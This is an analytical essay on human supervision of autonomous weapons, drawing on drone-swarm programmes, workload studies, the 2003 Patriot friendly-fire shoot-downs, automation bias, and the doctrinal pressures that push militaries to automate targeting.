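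Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser said in the announcement that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and that the military and industry were building capabilities to cut workload. Strasiser has a stake in the programme's success because he is the chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which the Pentagon set up to speed its adoption of robots. But MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which he and Owen West promised that the Pentagon would use evidence from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to keep.

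### Group control in tests and in combat

Some group-control systems are already flying. On 8 January 2026, in the first experiment of a Pentagon programme called Swarm Forge, a leader drone and three expendable attack drones hit three mock tanks almost simultaneously. Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion, coordinated the drones. They carried live warheads, according to the Polish technology site Chip.pl.

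Ukrainian units use similar systems on a small scale. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an *Economist* article reprinted in The Straits Times, describes two of them. Pasika, from Sine Engineering in Lviv, sends drones to circle over an area until their operator gives them targets. Swarmer, from a company of the same name, has let one operator run a scout and two bombers. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* summarises footage of a Chinese system called Atlas, which the state broadcaster CCTV showed on 25 March 2026.

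| System | What the operator decided | What the software decided | If contact is lost | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (in development) | Effects, limits, timing and priorities | Each vehicle's tasks | Must keep working and show the true state of the link | The Pentagon |
| Swarm Forge test | The targets, according to Auterion | How the drones divided and timed the attack | Each drone pursues its assigned task | The Pentagon and Auterion |
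| Pasika | The waiting area and the targets | The route there and the circling | Not described | Its maker and a Ukrainian drone operator |
| Swarmer | The target, found with the scout | The bombers' attack | Not described | Its maker and press reports |
| Atlas | Unclear | Reconnaissance, choice of target, launch and attack | Not described | Chinese state media |

The accounts of Swarm Forge differ on the most important decision, the choice of targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single person designated the targets. Both could be true if the person chose the tanks and the leader drone then found them with its camera, but the video is too short to confirm this.

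Nemyx drones carry on after losing contact with the operator. Operators usually want this in a search, because the drone can bring its pictures home. In an attack, an operator who notices a mistake after the link drops probably cannot call the drone back. If a drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target, so the swarm may still complete an attack that the operator no longer wants.

The Ukrainian systems have the strongest claim to practical use, although nobody has published measurements of their operators' work. A drone operator in Ukraine's National Guard told *The Economist* that Pasika had helped stop massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. Saving labour is also an attraction, since even the smallest drone can otherwise need up to six people to control and maintain it.

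Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25 drones, but some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away. The main obstacle is the radio network through which drones share data. The RISE team had similar trouble when its first messaging software broke down beyond a few tens of vehicles because so many radios were transmitting at once. The engineers had to write their own software.

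Russia's V2U attack drone partly avoids this problem by using wings of different colours. The drone with red wings might take the most important target, and the next drone watches to see whether it hits. But if a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may attack out of turn, and the drones behind follow it. An operator looking at a map might not know why the group's plan had changed.

The evidence for Atlas is the weakest. SlashGear noted that everything known about the system comes from Chinese state media and affiliated experts. CCTV reported that one command vehicle can manage up to 96 drones, the load of two launch vehicles. In the demonstration, the software picked out a command vehicle from three similar targets in a prepared strike zone, which is much easier than finding one on a road full of traffic.

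### Where the work goes

In the older experiments, operators could manage about twelve missiles or a handful of drones. The OFFSET operators ran many times that number because they seldom had to deal with vehicles one at a time. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of CCAST's two commanders at Fort Campbell. Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the surrounding noise. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

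Only 377 of the 12,181 estimates reached that level, about 3 percent, or roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person could supervise a hundred varied robots, and their data support this for two experts who had a good deal of help.

On 16 November the team launched as many of its 91 real vehicles as it could in front of a large group of visitors. The commander was overloaded for 16 percent of the first 35 minutes, but only about 5 percent of the rest of the shift. The commander's estimated workload was highest while trying to work out which drones were still blocked, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest unbroken overload of that shift lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was counting the vehicles still active and the drones that needed new batteries. Other peaks came while the commander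 was preparing orders, particularly to free blocked vehicles or send out more.

Julie Adams said in the Oregon State interview that workload rose while a commander adjusted a play and fell sharply after the commander issued it. Starting a prepared mission plan hardly changed workload, because the commander only had to press a button. The team had already written the plan and tested it in simulation.

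On 17 November, gusts reached 28 miles per hour and the radio network kept failing, so the team decided to test just two drones. The interface crashed, and after it restarted, the symbol for the order did not appear on the commander's display. The commander became overloaded while fixing this, although only two drones had a task. Counting vehicles is a poor way to predict workload when the software is failing.

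The estimates are rough. The commanders' headset could not hold an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model's average value for visual workload. This would hide any visual peaks, and one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. But stress raises heart rate and breathing, so some estimates were probably too high. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system since 2017. On the main days of the trial, their swarms had 81 to 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones. The simulated vehicles carried out their tasks automatically, so they gave the commanders less trouble.

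The phrase "one operator" also leaves out many people. RISE had a commander who chose what to do, an operator who gave the orders, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition and an officer who ran operations in the field. Eight or nine support staff and a network engineer helped them. With 174 vehicles, that was about 13 per person. An army would not need all the safety staff, but somebody would still have to change the batteries, which last 10 to 20 minutes in a typical small drone.

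RISE's operator could not always keep the swarm busy, either. Some vehicles sat idle when hardware failed or the automation fell short. The ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware and new plays to solve these problems. They may be right, but a swarm that also attacked and entered buildings would need more orders and probably more checking.

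The operator is therefore central in a different sense from the one in the Pentagon's announcement. Orchestration software removes most of the steering and much of the repetitive ordering, but the operator, or somebody else on the team, still has to plan beforehand, check what the swarm has done and rescue vehicles that get into trouble. These jobs tend to arrive together. Bad weather, for example, can block routes, cut radio links and drain batteries at the same time.

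Losing vehicles does not necessarily make an operator's job feel easier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked them what colour it was. When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to rate their workload higher than if it had stayed the same size. This effect disappeared after large changes. The task involved only watching, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of the monitoring in a real swarm, so operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

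Some evidence from soldiers is more encouraging. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports on an Army Research Laboratory study from September 2026, in which soldiers fought a human-controlled enemy in a two-week simulation. They coordinated well, and their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. But the study involved only 13 soldiers, with a manned control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and some shared drones.

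## When supervision shrinks to a veto

A light workload does not show that an operator is supervising well. The soldiers who ran the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries in 2003 had little to do for most of a shift, yet within two weeks of the invasion of Iraq they had shot down two friendly aircraft and targeted a third. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, not an unmanned vehicle, but its crews did much the same work as someone supervising armed drones. They sat in a van, watched symbols on a screen and oversaw networked software that identified objects and could launch weapons by itself.

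John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human errors behind the shoot-downs. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he argued that Patriot had come to resemble the Army's planned network-centric systems more than its existing systems.

### Three incidents in eleven days

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The software's criteria for that symbol covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those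 Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria.

The battery then challenged the aircraft using identification friend or foe, a system in which a transponder on military aircraft answers coded radio signals. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted challenge, most likely because its transponder had lost power without alerting the aircrew. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The crew fired, and the inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

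Cummings and colleagues give a simpler account in their draft chapter on network-centric operations. They attribute the Patriot incidents to the automatic mode (management by exception), in which operators had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They give no source for that figure, and the official accounts do not match it. The British inquiry put the decision time for the crew in the Tornado incident at about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report puts it at less than ten seconds. These figures may time different parts of the engagement. The British summary also describes the crew as launching the missile and does not mention the automatic mode. It calls the battery "autonomous" in the sense that it was operating apart from its headquarters. Fifteen seconds may be a fair general figure for a Patriot veto, but it has not been established for the Tornado incident.

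The second incident fits the MIT account better. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that a crew left their battery on automatic to take cover, and that its radar mistook an American F-16 for an enemy. With the crew under cover, a 15-second veto period would have given no protection. The F-16's pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, but nobody was injured. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* dates the incident to 24 March, a day earlier than Cummings and colleagues do.

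By 2 April commanders had added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. That day the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were on automatic, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

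US Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command wrote in its summary that two batteries and the headquarters all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the headquarters then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley's account does, and his team had read the inquiry documents, so his seems more likely.

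Central Command's account adds one important detail, which is that each report made the others more convincing. The operators became "increasingly confident" because several units seemed to have detected the same missile. Suppose that each of two batteries has a 1 percent chance of reporting a false missile at a given moment. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

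or once in 10,000 such moments. If the same interference fools both, they will be wrong together once in 100. Cummings and colleagues mention that Patriot batteries close to one another were known to produce false targets on one another's screens, so a common cause is quite possible. The sums with which Alberts and colleagues promoted networking in 1999 made the same assumption of independence.

### Rare mistakes in a crowded sky

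The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight definite successes and one probable one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two shoot-downs in that many flights comes to

41,000 ÷ 2 = 20,500

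or one for every 20,500 sorties. But out of eleven engagements by American Patriot units, two were of friendly aircraft, or 18 percent. The first figure is not an error rate for the software, since many flights never came near a battery and some misidentifications did not end in a launch. Still, the comparison shows how a system that is almost always right about aircraft can be wrong in nearly one launch out of five, simply because there are so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles.

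The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. Hawley traces the mismatch to the automatic mode's logic, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where tracks are more ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its mind because of Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

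### Boredom, then panic

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is tiring, and people are bad at it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes lost situation awareness and decaying skills as the two main drawbacks of turning operators into supervisors. According to an Army briefing quoted in *Government Executive*, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

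In the minute of panic, the crew could see the computers' conclusion but had little to compare it with. MIT Technology Review describes the control station as displaying such conclusions as icons. An icon for an anti-radiation missile does not in itself show whether the track fits the criteria well or only barely. The crews also knew little about those criteria. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on the war, rated general knowledge of Patriot's initial settings and how they affected the air battle as "minimal". It adds that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about the anomalies they were seeing, so a crew looking at a false track might not have known that others had seen false tracks too.

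The Patriot crew also had more to fear for themselves from holding fire than from firing, since a real missile might have killed them, while a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would kill someone else. Their training pushed them towards firing too, because it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. For about 20 years, systems such as Patriot had operated under a legal requirement for "positive human control", but in his experience this could mean little more than having somebody in the seat. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Nobody properly fixed this or covered it in crew training, and developers assumed that operators would compensate.

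Hawley has a personal stake in this argument, because the Army ignored his 1992 warning about the automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board also found that operators needed more control, and the British inquiry criticised the same habit of trusting the system. Hawley claims only to have foreseen the kinds of error that would occur, not when or how often.

### How far automation bias explains it

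Hawley diagnosed automation bias in his 2007 report, and experiments show that the effect is real. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of students in a simulated flying task, some of whom had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though it was contradicted by other instruments they knew to be fully reliable. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

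A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a decision to fire. Participants saw images briefly, judged whether they showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants' decisions changed to match the robot's, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were not soldiers, and the images were deliberately hard to judge, so people had good reason to doubt themselves, but the robot's random responses contained no information about the images.

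Some people defer to AI more than others. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Although the study did not test this, a short introductory course might produce the most trusting operators if the pattern carries over to soldiers.

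The diagnosis of automation bias fits the Patriot crews only partly. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, participants could have found the correct reading on another dial. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable check, because they lacked the unencrypted codes and the wider air picture, and the aircraft's transponder was silent. They could have waited but did not. Otherwise, they accepted the computer's label more because they lacked better information than because of bias, and warning operators about automation bias would not have provided that information.

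The same question now applies to software that proposes ground targets. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI describes press reports that American forces used AI to speed up targeting in the war with Iran, and says it is unclear whether analysts could truly assess the recommendations. An analyst who receives many more proposed targets in the same hours has less time to assess each one, even if none has a deadline.

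### Who answers for the launch

Mary Cummings argued in 2004 that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer" between operators and the harm they cause. One of her examples was a program for planning missile strikes that had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She starts from evidence that people hurt others more readily from a distance, including Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants gave what they believed were electric shocks more willingly when they could not see or hear the victim. A screen adds to that distance. Automation adds a second buffer, because operators who accept a recommendation can feel that the computer made the decision.

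Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est took this further in 2010 with the "cubicle warrior", who fights from behind a screen. They argued that screens, procedures and remote weapons together condition operators to dehumanise the enemy, so that operators no longer properly grasp what they are doing. Software that filters images, software with built-in moral judgements, and faster decisions would further reduce their control. Since people need both knowledge and control to be responsible for an act, they concluded that it would be unreasonable to hold cubicle warriors responsible for their decisions.

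Defenders of drones reply that distance can improve judgement. Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that an operator whose own life is not in danger can hold fire until the target is clear. Drone crews may watch the same person for hours or days and then see the results of a strike, unlike a pilot passing at high speed. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found in 2013 that American drone pilots received mental-health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of manned aircraft, after adjusting for differences between the groups. This is weak evidence against the picture of a detached operator, since long shifts could cause distress just as guilt could.

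Cummings's second buffer, the computer's apparent authority, fits Patriot much better than either side's argument does. Patriot crews had no video of a person to become attached to or detached from, and they did not have days to watch. They also believed that they or the troops they were protecting were under attack, so distance from danger cannot explain why they fired.

Another reply is that people also make fatal mistakes that automation doesn't cause. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Hawley himself supports near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, in which operators who insisted on checking every launch would be overwhelmed. A veto can also do harm if a nervous operator uses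 it to stop the system from engaging a real missile.

No operator was held responsible for the 2003 shoot-downs. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent and had fired within its rules in "perceived self-defense." In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair, and Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

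Royakkers and van Est would probably see this as support, and it is reasonable not to blame soldiers for doing what the Army had trained them to do. But that does not mean no one was responsible. Other people chose the broad missile criteria, sent a battery into action before its communications equipment had arrived, and left known classification errors out of the training, and they had far more than a minute to make those decisions.

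### Making the veto useful

The inquiries and experiments suggest a different remedy for each failure, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

| Failure | Measure | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Hold fire for as long as the threat allows | The British inquiry's judgement that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado |
| Nothing to check the label against | Working links, more than one means of identification, the track's speed and height beside its icon | The inquiry thought a wider picture would have helped; experiments favour showing facts over recommendations alone |
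| Training in routines | Exercises with false alarms and surprises | Army, British and Defense Science Board reviews all faulted training; no trial shows fewer shoot-downs |
| Automatic mode in the wrong conditions | Require approval by default and narrow the software's criteria | The F-16 incident and the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles |

Time is the easiest of these to write into law. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It bases the number partly on a laboratory study of drivers, who needed several seconds to understand a traffic scene. But ARI also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, which makes five seconds look like too few. The proposal exempts defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, so it might not cover Patriot,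 its main example. ARI acknowledges that time alone is not enough, and the Tornado battery's crew apparently had a minute, twelve times the proposed minimum.

Independent evidence would probably have done more, and some of it has to come from outside the battery. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a controlling authority check every aircraft's transponder after take-off, and that crews get a cockpit warning of every kind of transponder failure. Links to other units help only if those units can be wrong in different ways, as the F/A-18 case showed. A screen that displays "two batteries agree" should therefore also show whether both use the same kind of radar.

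Letting the computer engage missiles automatically but requiring approval for aircraft would have protected neither the Tornado nor the F/A-18, because that rule relies on the software to classify targets correctly. The software had labelled the Tornado as a missile, and by Hawley's account the F/A-18 was shot down because of a phantom missile. Requiring approval for every engagement would have stopped an unattended battery from firing at the F-16, but it would not have saved the Tornado if the crew of the battery that hit it did choose to fire.

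The standby rule failed for the more mundane reason that it turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot. The Predator B's consoles had a similar flaw, since the same lever controlled a camera on one and the fuel on the other. A warning on the director's screen might have prevented the second shoot-down by making clear that any launcher made ready would fire at once. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested such a warning, but one would have been cheap to add.

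After a Patriot unit shot down a friendly F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles, at friendly aircraft or anything else. Hawley considers it lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came, because getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile.

The Army also changed the crews' work. It added oversight to the chain of decisions, taught trainees to question the system's classifications, and tried out a larger coordination centre because it believed two people in a van were no longer enough. In a 2006 test of the new centre and new software, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common. Hawley blamed this partly on poor preparation of the soldiers in the test, so the result does not show that the changes were useless. In 2017 he reported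 that such errors still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

The Defense Science Board wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed them on. These unscripted events are the best available test of how well a veto works. If instructors also recorded how many false tracks each crew rejected and how many real missiles it wrongly let through, commanders would know how much protection the operator was adding before they relied on it in a war.

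## How doctrine creates pressure for more automation

The Army let the Patriot air defence system launch missiles by itself because crews had so little time to respond to an incoming warhead. Some writers expected the same reasoning to spread to the rest of warfare. They argued that a force that connects more sensors and acts faster will eventually have to let machines make decisions, even if its commanders would rather not. This claim is easier to judge one task at a time, because a need to automate a vehicle's steering does not by itself create a need to automate the choice of targets.

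### Thomas Adams's prediction

Thomas Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, made the argument early and in full in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He borrowed the term "human space" from Robert Bunker for the part of a battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses. War began to move beyond that space when radar let crews fire at blips on a screen. Adams expected the next generation of weapons to be so fast, small and numerous that people could no longer direct them.

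Paul Mann of *Aviation Week* summarised the article that December, in a report that I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum. By Mann's account, Adams blamed the loss of control mainly on automated information systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff maintained that technology could only equip soldiers, not replace them. Adams replied that the difference between a machine that assists with an attack decision and one that makes the decision "is a matter of programming".

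The remark about programming is true but incomplete. On Patriot, the step from management by consent to management by exception was indeed a change of mode. But the remark doesn't explain who has the authority to change the mode or why they would do it.

Adams also pointed to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which in 2000 added $246.3 million for unmanned combat systems. The committee wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The armed forces missed both targets. The example fits the argument poorly, since the senators chose their goals long before any battlefield had become too fast for people. Adams thought future generations might see tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines", a line that Air & Space Forces Magazine later quoted.

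The article ran several pressures together, and later writers added others. They affect different parts of an operator's job.

| Pressure | How it arises | What it favours automating first |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Everything except the person gets faster | Choosing a response and, against missiles, firing |
| Volume | Sensors collect more than people can watch | Finding and sorting possible targets |
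| Manpower | Vehicles outnumber operators | Steering, navigation and the division of tasks |
| Communications | Jamming or distance cuts the link | Navigation and the last part of an attack |
| Rivalry | Each side expects the other to automate | Whatever the opponent seems to be automating |

### The slowest part of the cycle

The tempo argument needs only a little arithmetic. If a person takes *h* seconds to make a decision and everything else takes *m* seconds, the person's share of the total is

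*h* / (*h* + *m*)

Suppose an officer needs 60 seconds to approve a strike, and detecting the target, passing messages and aiming take another 300. Approval accounts for 60/360, or 17 percent, of the total time. If a better network cuts the other steps to 30 seconds, approval's share rises to 60/90, or 67 percent. The officer is no slower than before, but approval is now the main place where an engineer can save more time.

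American planners have been trying to shorten the other steps for decades. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* traces this idea from the "reconnaissance-strike complex" of Soviet planners in the 1980s through network-centric warfare to the Pentagon's "third offset strategy" of 2014. All three aimed to cut the time between detecting a target and striking it. In this sense, network-centric doctrine creates pressure for automation, and the pressure grows as the doctrine succeeds.

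However, the calculation leaves out the missile's flight time. If the missile takes another 20 minutes to arrive, removing the officer's minute would shorten the total by less than 5 percent. The tempo argument is therefore weak for an attack on a bridge, though it is strong for defending a ship that a missile is about to hit. It also has little bearing on steering, which computers took over for other reasons.

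Military writers usually discuss speed in terms of the OODA loop, Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up every stage except the decision, which they think will still need a person "on the loop". They also describe a more extreme idea, "hyperwar", in which machines on both sides react almost instantly and human decisions nearly disappear.

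Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects that this use of Boyd leaves out his most important stage, orientation, in which commanders draw on experience, culture and what has happened so far to make sense of what they observe. A faster loop is not much use to a commander who has misunderstood the situation. Johnson thinks automation generally works best where information is good and the judgement is fairly predictable. Predicting the path of a ballistic missile comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike predicting how a crowd will behave.

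Johnson also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene, and a complex system fails in ways that its designers did not foresee. A fast automated network would be both tightly coupled and complex. A human step slows the network, but it also gives people a chance to notice that something has gone wrong.

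Network-centric doctrine gave armies a reason to automate, but it also offered another way to speed up strikes. Often much of the delay in a strike comes from waiting for a higher headquarters, and an army can remove that delay by letting a junior officer approve the strike. The doctrine's idea of self-synchronisation was a version of this.

### More video than people can watch

Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, warned around 2010 that the service's many sensors would soon produce more data than it could handle. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use software to look for people and vehicles in drone video, because analysts could not keep up.

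Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022. An analyst watching full time, at 2,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to see it all. Much of it is presumably dull or repetitive, but a person or a program has to determine which parts are.

This pressure favours automating the gathering and analysis of information but not, in principle, the making of decisions. A person who is shown ten marked vehicles instead of ten hours of video may even have more time to consider each vehicle.

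In practice, faster analysis leads to more decisions. A targeting officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that the Maven software made it possible to sign off about 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That leaves about 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The officer still makes each decision, but at that rate can do little more than check for obvious errors. Commanders could instead use the time saved to examine 30 targets more carefully, so the loss of scrutiny comes from how they use the software.

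Some strategists apply the argument to generals as well. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020), a critical commentary, describes their view that the growth in sensor data, combined with the speed of war, makes it almost impossible for people to follow a battle, so machines must help to command it. But the volume of data alone is only a reason to have machines summarise the battle for a general, not to have them issue the general's orders.

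### Too many vehicles, too few people

Manpower is the oldest of the five pressures and probably the least controversial, because it mainly affects the inner control loops. One soldier cannot steer four robots by hand, so an army that wants this ratio has to automate steering and route-following. Weapon release can stay manual because it takes very little of an operator's time.

The number of operators an army needs depends on how many vehicles it uses at once, rather than how many it owns. Suppose an army buys 100,000 one-way attack drones and each flies for half an hour. That is 50,000 hours of flying, so 100 crews, each flying 500 hours a year, could use up the whole stock in a year by hand. But if the army wants to launch 1,000 drones at the same moment, it needs 1,000 crews or much better software. The pressure to automate therefore comes from the wish to attack in mass.

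Ukraine's army is short of soldiers and uses drones in enormous numbers, yet through 2025 pilots still flew most of its small attack drones by hand. This suggests that a shortage of people does not lead directly to automation. OCHI alone gathered video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Ukraine has dealt with the shortage mainly by using drone crews for work that infantry and artillery would otherwise do, and only to a small extent by giving each operator more drones. That appears to be changing with Pasika, Swarmer and similar systems, but Ukraine has already used drones on a vast scale with roughly one crew for each drone in the air.

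Ukraine's shortage of drone pilots pushes it to automate the tedious parts of flying but does not require drones to choose their own targets. Software that holds a drone steady or flies it to a waiting area shortens training and lets less skilled recruits do the job.

Automation also creates work. Around 2011, when the US Air Force was expanding its Predator fleet, its vice chief of staff, General Philip Breedlove, said that staffing unmanned aircraft was the service's biggest staffing problem. The aircraft needed pilots working in shifts, mechanics, and analysts to watch the video.

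Under the Pentagon's newest plans, the services also evidently expect to need many people to run robots, though the robots may well save soldiers from some dangerous jobs. The Pentagon intends to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November called for the services to be given direction on robotics career fields by 4 December. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes an Army order to expand such career fields and to create autonomous units for aviation, armour, artillery and supply.

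The memo also gives a motive that has little to do with the five pressures. Vincent quotes part of the command's mission as "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons, and a cheap drone flown by a person can do that.

### When the link fails

Network-centric forces depend on radio links, which gives an enemy good reason to jam them. A vehicle that needs constant instructions becomes useless or crashes when its link is jammed. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a vehicle should do without an operator, and the options differ widely in how much they delegate to it.

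| What the drone does after losing its link | What the software must be able to do | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Lands or flies home | Navigate, perhaps without satellite signals | Nobody |
| Finishes its planned route and records video | Navigate and work its camera | Nobody |
| Finishes an attack on a vehicle the pilot has marked | Keep the same vehicle in view and steer towards it | The pilot, before the link fails |
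| Searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Recognise a tank and decide to attack | The software |

The war in Ukraine has put great pressure on designers to reach the third row. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely because of Russian electronic warfare. In 2025 they reported that jamming and other causes kept 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones from reaching their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots.

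Jammers often sit on or near the vehicles they protect, so the picture tends to break up in the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has found the target. Guidance software takes over at that point. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Taking the middle of each range, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls

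from 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7 to 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3

These figures come largely from people working with the systems, so they may overstate the improvement. Even half the improvement would be a strong reason to install the software. But the pilot still chooses the target, and the computer steers for the last few seconds.

The war in Ukraine also shows that forces can counter jamming without making drones more autonomous. One of the most successful methods, used by Russian units from 2024 and later by Ukrainian ones, was to fly drones that unrolled a thin optical fibre behind them, often for 10 kilometres or more. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps full control and a clear picture until impact. However, the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break.

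Fibre-optic control does not help on flights of several hundred kilometres or with large groups of drones. The pressure to automate targeting (the fourth row) is greater in these cases, since a target may have moved by the time the drone arrives. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can already search for and select targets by itself. How far jamming leads to automated targeting therefore depends on the drone's range and on whether its targets move.

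### Fear of falling behind

Unlike the other pressures, rivalry can push a military to automate any function, including the decision to fire, before automation has proved useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American leaders argue the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that automated firing causes accidents and friendly losses that cost a country *c*. If only one side automates, it gains *g*, and the side that does not loses *l*. If both automate, their advantages cancel and each just pays the cost. A country then has reason to automate first only if

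*g* > *c*

but has reason to follow if

*l* > *c*

When *c* is between *g* and *l*, neither side has a reason to start, but each would follow the other. A false report that the other side has started could be enough to make both start. Openness would help, although each side has military reasons for secrecy. If accidents are very harmful, so that *c* is larger than both *g* and *l*, copying a reckless opponent is a mistake.

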